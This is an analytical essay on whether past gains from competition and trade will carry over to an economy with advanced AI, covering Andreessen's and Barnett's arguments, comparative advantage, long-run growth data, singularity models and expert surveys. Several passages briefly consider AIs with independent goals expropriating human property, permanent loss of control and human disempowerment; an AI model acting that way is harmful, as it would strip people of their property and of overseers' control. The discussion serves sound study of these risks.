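# Whether the gains from past competition and trade will extend to advanced AI

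## The argument from past progress

Over roughly the last two centuries, incomes rose many times over in much of the world, and most people came to live longer, healthier lives. In the same period, more firms competed for customers, and people and countries traded more with one another. Some economists, investors and technologists infer that competition and trade will bring similar gains again in an economy full of artificial intelligence (AI). This inference, the argument from past progress, matters most for advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, which some writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

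The argument is about broad gains, meaning improvements that reach most people in absolute terms, whatever happens to their share of the total. Suppose an economy yields 100 units of income, with 60 paid for work and 40 for the use of capital and land. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, is 60 percent. If output doubles while the labour share drops to 40 percent, workers' income rises from 60 units to 80, while the income of capital and land owners rises from 40 to 120. If the labour share drops to 20 percent instead, workers get only 40 units and are worse off, unless they own some of the capital. So a falling labour share does not refute the argument, but a steep enough fall would weaken it.

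Few proponents write the argument out in steps. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Competition and trade produced broad gains in the past.
2. They did so through general mechanisms, which did not depend on the particular technologies of the time.
3. Those mechanisms will keep operating in an economy with advanced AI.
4. So competition and trade, in and with advanced AI, will probably bring broad gains too.

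Few people dispute that people got richer. It is harder to show that competition and trade caused the gains, because science, schooling and public health expanded in the same years. But most of the disagreement about AI is over whether the old mechanisms will keep working, and many who make the argument never say what those mechanisms are.

### The trend version: it has kept happening

The simplest version of the argument is that earlier machines also threatened jobs, people got richer anyway, and AI will be no different. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, made this argument in a 2023 a16z essay. He wrote that people have feared for their jobs since the mechanical loom, and that every time somebody insists that this time is different. He counted the outsourcing scare of the 2000s and the automation scare of the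 2010s as the latest false alarms, since by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, a later a16z essay, uses the tractor as one of its main examples. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent by 2017, and no permanent mass unemployment followed.

Economists who argue from history tend to rely on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and sets off further inventions, as steam, electricity and the personal computer did. AEI's *The end of work? Not yet, maybe not ever* treats the record of these technologies, which it considers one of net gains, as the proper baseline for AI. Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, is more guarded in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*.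 He said that innovation has led to broadly shared gains in the long run and judged that the early evidence on AI fits the usual pattern, but he also sketched a "jobless boom" in which AI spreads so fast that a large share of the population becomes unemployable. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, likewise makes the outcome depend on organisation, distribution and policy. The newsletter essay *The pause before the gale* calls the general outlook the "gradualist Acela Corridor Consensus", after the train that links Washington, New York and Boston.

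A trend alone gives no basis for predicting when it will stop, and it depends on where one starts counting. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations pressed on scarce farmland and wages fell back to subsistence. Someone extrapolating from that record in 1750 would have wrongly forecast more of the same. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that some economists similarly object to modelling AI as a one-time shock like electricity, when AI may go on improving. Paul Krugman, introducing a primer on two centuries of worry about machines, grants that this history "can't tell us what will happen next". Still, two centuries of failed predictions of mass unemployment are a good reason to distrust the next one if it rests on the same reasoning.

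### The mechanism version: it happened for a reason

Andreessen also gave the reasons, most fully in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). A sale happens only if both buyer and seller expect to benefit. Economists call such an interaction positive-sum, meaning that its total gains exceed its total losses, so all parties could come out ahead. Competition between sellers then lowers prices, which increases consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. If a woman would have paid $50 for a lamp but pays $30, her surplus is $20. If a rival shop forces the price down to $20, her surplus rises to $30. She spends the savings on other goods, whose makers then need to hire. Employers also compete for workers, so they have to pay them for the value they add.

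In his essay for a16z, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that creators of technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it generates and the rest goes to everyone else. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. He writes that its makers will "compete furiously" because a seller earns most by reaching the largest possible market, so users will end up with most of the value.

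This argument is better than the trend because critics can examine each step. One weak point is the word "could" in the definition of positive-sum. A sale benefits the two people who agree to it, but other people can still lose. When a mill sold cheap cloth, the mill owner and the customer both gained, but a handloom weaver who had no part in the sale could lose work. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) call the belief that better machines raise everyone's living standards the "productivity bandwagon." They accept that living standards have improved since the Industrial Revolution, but object that the long view hides the several hundred thousand weavers whom the power loom displaced.

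The step from productivity to wages is also weak. Andreessen correctly states the standard theory that employers in a competitive market pay workers their marginal productivity, meaning the extra output from one more worker. He then claims that technology raises pay by making workers more productive. But a machine can raise output per worker while lowering what one more worker would add. For example, a warehouse with robots and three supervisors can have very high output per worker and still gain nothing from hiring a fourth supervisor.

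Andreessen considers the case in which AI replaces all existing human labour. He argues that productivity would soar, prices would fall to almost nothing, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could" to meet it. If AI then took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. The fall in prices is plausible for anything that AI can make cheaply. But the argument seems to assume that employers would still hire people, which is the point in dispute, because it gives no reason why they would choose people for the new work when AI could do that too.

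### Comparative advantage in numbers

The usual answer to that objection is comparative advantage, an idea Andreessen takes from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. A person has a comparative advantage in a good if she gives up less of other goods to produce it than her trading partner would, even if her partner is better at making it.

Suppose Ana can bake 10 loaves or catch 5 fish in an hour, while Ben can bake 3 loaves or catch 3 fish. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 2 loaves for every fish she catches, while Ben gives up only 1. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in fish, and Ana has it in bread. Each works eight hours. If they trade, Ben gives Ana 10 fish for 15 loaves.

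| | Loaves | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| Ana without trade (4 hours on each good) | 40 | 20 |
| Ben without trade (4 hours on each good) | 12 | 12 |
| Ana with trade (6 hours baking, 2 fishing) | 45 | 20 |
| Ben with trade (8 hours fishing) | 15 | 14 |

Ana ends up with 5 more loaves and no fewer fish, and Ben has more of both. The result holds however unequal their abilities are, as long as each gives up a different amount of fish to make a loaf. Andreessen concludes that comparative advantage in a free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

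The example does not fully support his conclusion. It compares trade with no trade, but does not show whether 15 loaves and 14 fish are enough for Ben to live on, which is Barnett's objection when people apply the principle to human wages. The example also assumes that Ben can get to the river, that Ana does not just take his catch, and that Ana has only eight hours to spend. If she could copy herself easily, she might have little use for Ben. According to MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), Ricardo himself at first believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers, but changed his mind after he saw the weavers' wages collapse.

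### Barnett's aristocrats

Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, accept that full automation may push wages below subsistence. They still expect most people to live far better, on investments, property and government transfers rather than wages (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil 2025, *Life after work*).

He borrowed his historical comparison with the landowning aristocracy from an opponent. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a blogger who writes as Beren asked why aristocrats lost their dominance, even though they owned most of the capital and ran the political system when industrialisation began. Beren's answer was partly that capital itself changed. Factories and railways earned more than land, and most of the growth went to newcomers. People who own today's assets might lose their position to AI in the same way.

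Barnett accepts that the aristocracy declined but denies that this was a disaster. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he argues that many aristocrats invested in industry and did well. Even those who didn't invest often kept or improved their standard of living, he argues, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. His argument depends on distinguishing relative disempowerment, which is losing one's share of wealth and influence, from absolute disempowerment, which is losing the means to meet one's own needs. He had made this distinction in April 2024, in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, where he imagined people with less than 1 percent of world income and a high standard of living. In January 2025, he raised the aristocratic comparison in response to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit 2025) and added that the change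 improved life for most people who were not aristocrats.

Commenters under Beren's post disagreed about how well the aristocrats did. One observed that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another asked about the French royals, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty, and suggested that people notice the families who survived. A third asked for a breakdown of what typically happened to an aristocrat, but nobody had one. So the comparison establishes that a group can lose its dominance while many of its members stay comfortable, but not how likely that is. A commenter under Barnett's own post objected that other people gained on the aristocrats by earning wages, whereas AIs might not earn more than their running costs unless the law intervened.

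Unlike AIs, the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats needed the same air, food and climate as the people they displaced. Barnett sets this worry aside by definition, since he counts a transition as peaceful only if AIs neither steal humanity's wealth nor make the planet uninhabitable. He also argues that legal rights would make peace the rational choice for AIs, and much of his case depends on this.

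Andreessen and Barnett reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite views of what AI is. Andreessen describes AI as a tool that people own and control and that "doesn't have goals". Barnett expects AIs to have preferences of their own and thinks that people can trade with them. If Andreessen is wrong that AI lacks goals, his market argument needs support from an argument like Barnett's.

### The conditions behind the record

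The basic reply to both men is that competition was broadly beneficial only while certain supporting conditions held, and advanced AI might remove some of them.

| Supporting condition | What it did | Features of advanced AI that might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Producers needed human labour | Growth raised the demand for workers | General substitution for labour; cheap copying |
| People could leave, strike or vote | Employers and governments had to share gains | General substitution for labour; speed |
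| Law and custom protected property | The strong had to buy what they wanted | Independent goals |
| Harms were bounded and people could correct them | Societies survived their mistakes | Speed; irreversible error |

Economists describe the labour condition by calling capital and labour gross complements if abundant capital raises labour's share of income, and gross substitutes if it lowers that share. Lorries and drivers are roughly complements. A country with plenty of lorries and few drivers pays its drivers well. A self-driving lorry is a substitute for a driver. Past machines took over particular tasks and left people the rest, whereas Barnett defines AGI as able to stand in for workers in all tasks, including ones that do not exist yet. The ability to copy AI makes this worse for wages. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects AI to follow electricity in spreading gains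 across many industries, but also calls it "synthetic labor" that firms can replicate almost instantly, which electricity was not.

People have leverage when they can leave, strike or vote, but leaving and striking work only if somebody would miss their labour. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* concludes that states and companies would lose their incentive to care about people once AI does the work. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin gives horses as the extreme case. After engines replaced them, their number in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, and they had no social power to object. Barnett and colleagues offer a good counterexample, child labour. As families grew richer, children stopped working and their lives improved, so a group can benefit from losing its economic role. But children had parents who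 cared about them, which suggests that people without economic leverage need some other protection.

In Barnett's view, people are protected largely by their property. The danger is that it could be expropriated, meaning taken by force or legal change without the owner's agreement. A retired person lives comfortably among stronger people because courts and police stop them from robbing her, and because most of them want courts and police for their own benefit. It is unclear whether AIs with independent goals would want the same, or whether governments would leave human property alone once they no longer depended on human workers.

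Past technologies gave people time to correct mistakes. Barr notes that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and warns that AI may leave workers and firms less time to adapt. Slow adjustment is harmful but survivable. An irreversible error, such as a permanent loss of control over powerful AI systems, would be different, and the past record offers little guidance on how likely one is because it includes only cases that people survived. Andreessen dismisses such fears as unscientific because no test would falsify them. This is a fair objection to a bare prediction of catastrophe, but a weaker one to doubts about whether the conditions that supported past gains will hold, since one can check whether employers still need people, whether owners keep what they own, and whether developers catch their mistakes in time.

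## Long-run records and what extending them predicts

The standard source for long-run incomes is the Maddison Project at the University of Groningen, which continues the work of the British economist Angus Maddison. Michail Moatsos's *Global Extreme Poverty* (2021) measures poverty by estimating how many people could not afford basic food, fuel, clothing and housing. James Riley's *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001* (2005) reconstructs early life expectancy, and Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, does the same for child deaths. The United Nations publishes the recent health figures.

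| World figure | Early estimate | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, in 2011 prices | about $1,100 (1820) | about $15,200 (2018) |
| People in extreme poverty | 76% (1820) | 10% (2018) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years (1800) | 73 years (2023) |
| Children who die before age five | 43% (1800) | 3.7% (2023) |

These gains are broad. A few billionaires can raise average income, but child mortality can fall from 43 percent to under 4 percent only if ordinary families benefit too. The share of people who were very poor fell from 76 percent to 10 percent, but their number stayed at a little under 800 million because the population grew about sevenfold, from about a billion to 7.6 billion.

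### How recent the rise is

Maddison's own estimates go back much further. He put average world income, in 1990 prices, at $467 in the year 1 and $667 in 1820, a rise of about 0.02 percent a year. At that rate, income would take about 3,500 years to double. Many of his early figures are little more than assumptions, since he often started from a bare subsistence income of $400 and adjusted it slightly. In a 2009 review, the economic historian Gregory Clark called all the estimates for years before 1820 fictions.

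Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2007) finds that an English labourer's wage bought less in 1800 than in 1450. *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson 2013) compiles death rates from hunter-gatherer groups and historical societies, and in both, close to half of all children died before adulthood. Living standards did improve in some periods. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry et al. 2015) estimates that income per person in England roughly doubled over the more than four centuries from 1270 to 1700. That growth was slow compared with the roughly fourteenfold rise in world income per person over two centuries since then.

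The argument from past progress rests on the period since about 1800, roughly 200 of the 10,000 or so years since farming began. This is a slight problem for the argument, because trade and competition existed long before then. Roman merchants shipped grain and olive oil across the Mediterranean, and Song-dynasty China had busy markets and paper money, yet most people in both places stayed poor. Trade and competition seem to have needed something else to have the effects they had after 1800.

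### What the series cannot show about cause

The series alone cannot separate the effects of trade and competition from those of science, schooling, public health, fossil fuels or the modern state, but the timing helps a little. World income per person doubled between 1820 and 1900, but life expectancy rose only from about 29 to 32 years. Most of the gain in health came later, and much of it did not depend on people getting richer. Samuel Preston's *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975) compared countries in the 1930s and the 1960s and found that life expectancy at any given income was higher in the 1960s. Preston estimated that rising incomes accounted for only 10 to 25 percent of the increase, so most of it came from things like vaccines, antibiotics and mosquito control. Competing firms made some of these, but governments and charities paid for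 much of the delivery.

Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel (2023) go much further in *Capitalism and Extreme Poverty*, arguing that extreme poverty was not the normal condition before capitalism and that wages and heights often fell when colonial powers drew a region into world markets. They date lasting improvement to around the 1880s in north-western Europe and the mid-twentieth century elsewhere, and credit it to labour, socialist and anti-colonial movements. Their wage data mostly cover urban labourers, though, when most people farmed. The largest fall in poverty on record, in China after 1978, followed the government's decision to let markets and foreign trade back in. But China already had near-universal primary schooling and basic rural health care by then, so this case also involves more than markets.

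### One history, several forecasts

Even if the cause were clear, forecasters would have to choose which trend to extend. The most familiar choice is American income per person, which has grown at about 2 percent a year for some 150 years (Charles Jones, *The Facts of Economic Growth*, 2016). At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and multiplies about twentyfold over the whole period. Jones (1995) found that a line fitted to the years 1880 to 1929 predicted American income in 1987 very well, despite the Depression and a world war in between. Electricity, cars and computers arrived without visibly changing the trend. On this record, the natural guess is that growth will stay near 2 percent with AI.

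World output over ten thousand years looks completely different, because it speeds up. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an explanation. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy, and growth of this kind behaves strangely. Write Y for world output and g for its growth rate. Under steady growth, g is constant. Under accelerating growth,

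g = a × Yᴮ,

where a and B are positive constants. If B is 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes under 14 and the one after that about 9. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years. Output becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

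In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated B at about 0.55. He added random shocks to the equation so that he could test how surprising each period was given the periods before it, and got a median date of 2047 for the explosion. He took the result as a sign that steady growth is not the normal state of human history, rather than as a literal forecast of infinite output, and noted that a version with exhaustible natural resources can end in collapse instead. Growth was faster than his model would have predicted during the industrial take-off, and slower in recent decades.

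Robin Hanson (2000), an economist at George Mason University, reached a different result from similar data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted three periods of steady growth, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The last figure is the doubling time his fitted curve eventually settles at, and the world economy has not grown that fast yet. The shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry sped growth up by factors of roughly 250 and 140. Another jump of that size would give an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Hanson wrote that the data only "weakly" suggest such a jump within a century.

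Extending the same historical record can therefore predict growth of 2 percent a year, an economy that doubles in under three weeks, or infinite output around 2047. More careful curve-fitting probably won't settle which is right. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the ancient data are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Roodman's and Hanson's projections both depend on the kind of early estimates that Clark called fictions.

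*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) looks for signs that the economy is heading towards explosive growth, or a singularity. In William Nordhaus's model, growth explodes if computers can substitute for other inputs easily enough. Then, as computing gets cheaper, firms use so much more of it that its share of the economy rises. If computers are poor substitutes, the inputs that remain scarce limit growth. An economy approaching a singularity should therefore show faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital and a rising share of computers and software within that capital. American data failed most of his tests. The capital share and the weight of information technology were rising, but so slowly that he put the threshold roughly a century away. His data end before the current generation of AI systems, so the result is dated, but anyone can rerun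 the tests each year.

The old acceleration stopped because population growth slowed from the 1960s on, as richer families chose to have fewer children. That broke Kremer's loop, since more output no longer meant more people to have ideas. AI could close the loop again if output can buy more AI researchers, which is a better reason to expect acceleration than any curve through ancient data. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, later Barnett's co-founders at Mechanize, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent, provided that someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. But this route to acceleration depends on AI replacing researchers, and the same ability could remove the need for human labour in general.

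### How few cases there are

A series with thousands of data points can contain very few independent cases. Britain industrialised first, and other countries copied its machines, bought its goods or competed with its armies. South Korea's growth is good evidence that industrialisation can spread, but it is not an independent industrial revolution.

Farming is the other great economic change in Hanson's series. World output grew a few hundredfold during the farming era, mostly because there were more people. The studies in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, 1984) found from bones and teeth that early farmers in many regions were less healthy than the foragers before them. So one of the two known jumps in growth produced broad gains, but farming apparently did not for thousands of years.

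Predictions from a streak can depend heavily on what one counts, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. After s successes in n tries, this simple formula puts the chance of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Counting each of the last 200 years as a success gives a 201/202 chance of another one, or more than 99 percent. Counting economic revolutions, with one success in two, gives 2/4, or 50 percent. Someone who says that progress has "always" continued is counting years, though the rule is far too crude to forecast anything about AI.

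Survivorship bias makes the long-run record look better than it was. William Baumol (1986) reported in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* that among 16 industrial countries, those that were poorer in 1870 grew faster afterward and caught up. Bradford De Long (1988) pointed out that these 16 were in the sample because they had ended up rich. When he instead chose countries that had looked promising in 1870, including Argentina, Chile and Portugal, most of the catching up disappeared. Humanity's record of surviving its own mistakes has the same bias, which Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call the anthropic shadow.

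Trends also break, in both directions. Thomas Malthus published his theory of subsistence wages in 1798, around the time it stopped being true in Britain. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to world population and published the result as *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, the date on which their curve reached infinity. The population growth rate peaked within the decade and has since fallen below 1 percent a year. Their curve fitted the past very well but failed because the reason behind it, that more food leads to more people, stopped holding.

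### The decline of war as a test case

War is a useful test because scholars have debated its trend for years, using better data than exists for AI. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, claimed in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined. One of his explanations is that trade gives people a reason to keep their trading partners alive. At the archaeological sites he tabulates, violence caused about 15 percent of deaths on average, compared with about 3 percent worldwide in the twentieth century, including both world wars. Battle deaths fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people a year during the Second World War to less than 1 in the early 2000s.

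Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) replied in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*. War deaths are fat-tailed, which means a handful of enormous wars account for most of the total, so past averages tend to be too low. Similarly, if a town has a ruinous flood once every 200 years on average, almost four in five 50-year records will not contain one, and estimates based on those records will understate the danger. Cirillo and Taleb studied wars over two thousand years and concluded that the true average toll of large wars is considerably higher than the recorded average. They also found no trend in the gaps between large wars. The very largest came on the order of a century apart. If such wars arrive at random once a century on average, the chance of a 70-year gap is about 50 percent, so the absence of such a war between 1945 and 2015 is not very surprising.

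Pinker answered that he had discussed fat tails himself and never claimed that another giant war was impossible. This is a fair defence of his book, but it leaves forecasters without most of what they would want from it.

Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, modelled the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a trend. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller separated how often states start using force from how deadly a war becomes once it has started. He found that, if anything, states used force increasingly often from 1816 to the end of the Cold War, and less often afterwards. He found no downward trend in how deadly wars become.

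Some tests do not support the sceptics. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) found a shift towards smaller wars, most likely around 1950. The typical war between states may well have become less deadly, and trade may have helped. But most war deaths occur in unusually large wars. AI could follow a similar pattern, with many years of ordinary gains and a small chance each year of an irreversible disaster. The good years would then provide growing evidence of the ordinary gains but very little evidence about the risk of disaster.

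### Will moral progress continue?

If advanced AI takes away people's economic leverage, they will depend more on the goodwill of whoever holds power. It would then matter a great deal whether moral attitudes keep improving. Prevailing views on slavery, women's rights and democracy have changed in ways that most people now approve of. The World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, finds that as societies become industrial and then post-industrial, they tend to move towards secular values and self-expression.

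William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that this convergence will continue by itself. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they note that people today unsurprisingly prefer modern values to older ones, because they grew up with them. They also give three explanations for the convergence that would not extend to a world with advanced AI. It may have been partly luck, since a German victory in the Second World War could have made values more authoritarian. Liberal values may have spread because industrial societies that held them did better economically, an advantage that might end once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have conformed to avoid wars and make trade easier. As a religious example of such conformity, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890 after heavy pressure from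 the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of plural marriage.

The economic explanation fits the idea of supporting conditions best. An employer who needs skilled, willing workers has a selfish reason to want them educated and free. If such reasons did much to change attitudes, the new attitudes might not outlast the demand for labour. It is hard to say how much they contributed. Abolitionists often argued against their own country's commercial interests, and attitudes can persist after their original cause has gone. People in rich countries still care for the old and the severely disabled, who produce little for sale.

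MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much past progress came from people speaking up for themselves through persuasion, protests and strikes. Farmed animals cannot do that, and digital minds might not either if designers make them willing to serve and never complain. How much progress there has been also depends on one's moral view. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might regret that families shrank. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

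Their standard, however, is much higher than that of the argument from past progress, which requires only broad gains. They ask whether most people will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, so that the future achieves most of what it could. If everyone became rich but philosophers still disagreed about morality, Andreessen would consider that a success, while MacAskill might consider it a serious loss.

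There are other reasons to discount the historical record. Material gains have not always made people happier. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, reported happiness has changed little since 1972, although income per person has more than doubled. Some past gains also brought new dangers, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, and nobody knows yet how much harm those will do. Moral progress has depended on people being able to change their minds and replace their rulers. A government or group that used AI to lock in its own values could end that progress, whatever the earlier trend.

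On the other hand, people who don't know why progress happened have some reason to expect the record to continue, because they may know even less about the theories that predict its end. This argument is strongest for futures that resemble the past, with human workers and voters.

### What economists and AI researchers expect

Another approach is to ask people who study the economy or build AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast how they expected the American economy to turn out, and how it would turn out under "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The participation rate in the table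 is the fraction of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

| Median forecast | Yearly growth, 2045–2049: expected | Yearly growth: rapid AI | Participation rate, 2050: expected | Participation rate: rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
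| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14 percent on average. Even if it happens, their median forecast for about the years when Roodman's fitted curve goes to infinity is growth at a pace Americans have seen before. In that scenario, they expect the richest 10 percent of households to hold 80 percent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, the share last reached that level in 1939. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in labor force participation under rapid progress, which is about 10 million jobs.

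These headline results do not include the labour share. Participation is a poor substitute for it, because people can keep their jobs while their wages fall behind profits, or stop working because they have grown rich.

The economists' forecasts add little support to the argument from past progress because they extend the same record. The economists expect growth to continue and most working-age people to keep working, which fits the argument. But many of them explained their modest growth forecasts by comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some doubted that a rich country could keep up double-digit growth because none ever has.

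Their medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario and found about a 14 percent chance that the participation rate would be below 45 percent in 2050. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The sample is also a weakness. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 finished the survey, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting for experience and region changed the results little, but it cannot correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who responded.

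AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues and analysed answers from 1,580 of them. The respondents put a 50 percent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The group could not fully explain the 56-year gap, which suggests that neither date deserves much trust.

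The researchers gave a median probability of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 18 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had criticised the framing of the 2023 round, arguing that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions got similar answers. This addresses the exact wording, but people may still give 5 or 10 percent to almost any alarming event they have never had to estimate. Portfolio notes that in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because someone can take a 10 percent risk seriously and still worry more about disinformation this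 year.

Most AI researchers are optimistic on balance, and experts are more optimistic than the public. In the 2023 round, 68 percent thought good outcomes from human-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, also reported by Portfolio, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults.

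## Studies that isolate the effects of trade and competition

Countries that trade more tend to be richer, and Cerdeiro and Komaromi (2017), in *Trade and Income in the Long Run*, note that they also tend to be less unequal. These correlations prove little about the effects of trade. A country that grows rich for some other reason will buy more from abroad, so higher income may cause more trade. Honest courts, good harbours and a healthy climate can also raise both trade and income. And governments often cut tariffs in the same years that they privatise firms and reform banks, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

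To isolate the effects of trade and competition, economists look for natural experiments, which are events that changed how much people traded or competed for reasons unrelated to how well their economy was doing.

### Japan's forced opening

Japan shut out almost all foreign trade for over two hundred years, until Western powers forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Within about seven years it had nearly free trade, and the treaties left its government little power to soften the change with tariffs.

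Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used this episode to estimate what a whole economy gains from comparative advantage. They valued Japan's imports and exports from 1868 to 1875 at Japanese prices from 1851 to 1853, before the opening. If a roll of cloth and a bale of silk each cost 10 coins in closed Japan, and foreigners later gave 3 rolls of cloth for 2 bales of silk, Japan would give up silk worth 20 coins at the old prices and receive cloth worth 30, a gain of 10 coins. Across all traded goods, the gain was at most 8 or 9 percent of national income. This figure is an upper limit because silk may have become more costly to produce as more people moved into making it.

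That gain is real but small compared with the fourteenfold rise in world income since 1820. An economy growing at 2 percent a year gains 9 percent in a little over four years. But the estimate leaves out the effects of foreign technology. Bernhofen and Brown chose years before Japan imported much Western machinery so that they could measure the gains from exchange alone, and they expect the longer-run effects of trade to be much larger. If they are right, only a little of modern growth comes from the kind of gain that Ana and Ben made by swapping bread for fish, and more comes from access to other people's inventions.

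The gains were also uneven. Cheap foreign cotton forced as much as a fifth of the mostly rural workforce out of making cotton textiles, while silk production more than doubled within ten years. Bernhofen and Brown cite figures from the historian Osamu Saito that imply the real wages of urban day labourers halved.

### Railways in colonial India

Before the railways, bullocks carried most of India's inland trade, covering no more than 30 kilometres a day. A train could carry the same goods 600 kilometres in a day. Donaldson (2018), in *Railroads of the Raj*, followed 192 districts from 1870 to 1930 and compared the change in farm income when the railway arrived with the change in other districts over the same years. Real agricultural income per acre rose by about 16 percent.

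The British may have built railways where they already expected growth. Donaldson tested for this using more than 40,000 kilometres of line that officials planned but never built. For example, the viceroy John Lawrence drew up a thirty-year programme that his successor cancelled because of the cost. If planners had been picking districts that were about to prosper anyway, the districts on these unbuilt lines should have prospered too. They showed no such effect, which makes this one of the more convincing studies of trade.

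Donaldson used a model of trade between districts to estimate that cheaper trade accounted for a little over half of the gain from the railways. In a 2010 working paper, Donaldson had attributed virtually all of the gain to trade, so the newer estimate of trade's share is probably less reliable than the 16 percent figure.

Income per acre also doesn't show who received the income. Landlords' rents can rise while their labourers earn no more, and the district records do not separate the two. There is some evidence that the railways helped the poorest, though. Robin Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, found that bad rains were much less likely to cause famine in a district once the railway had reached it.

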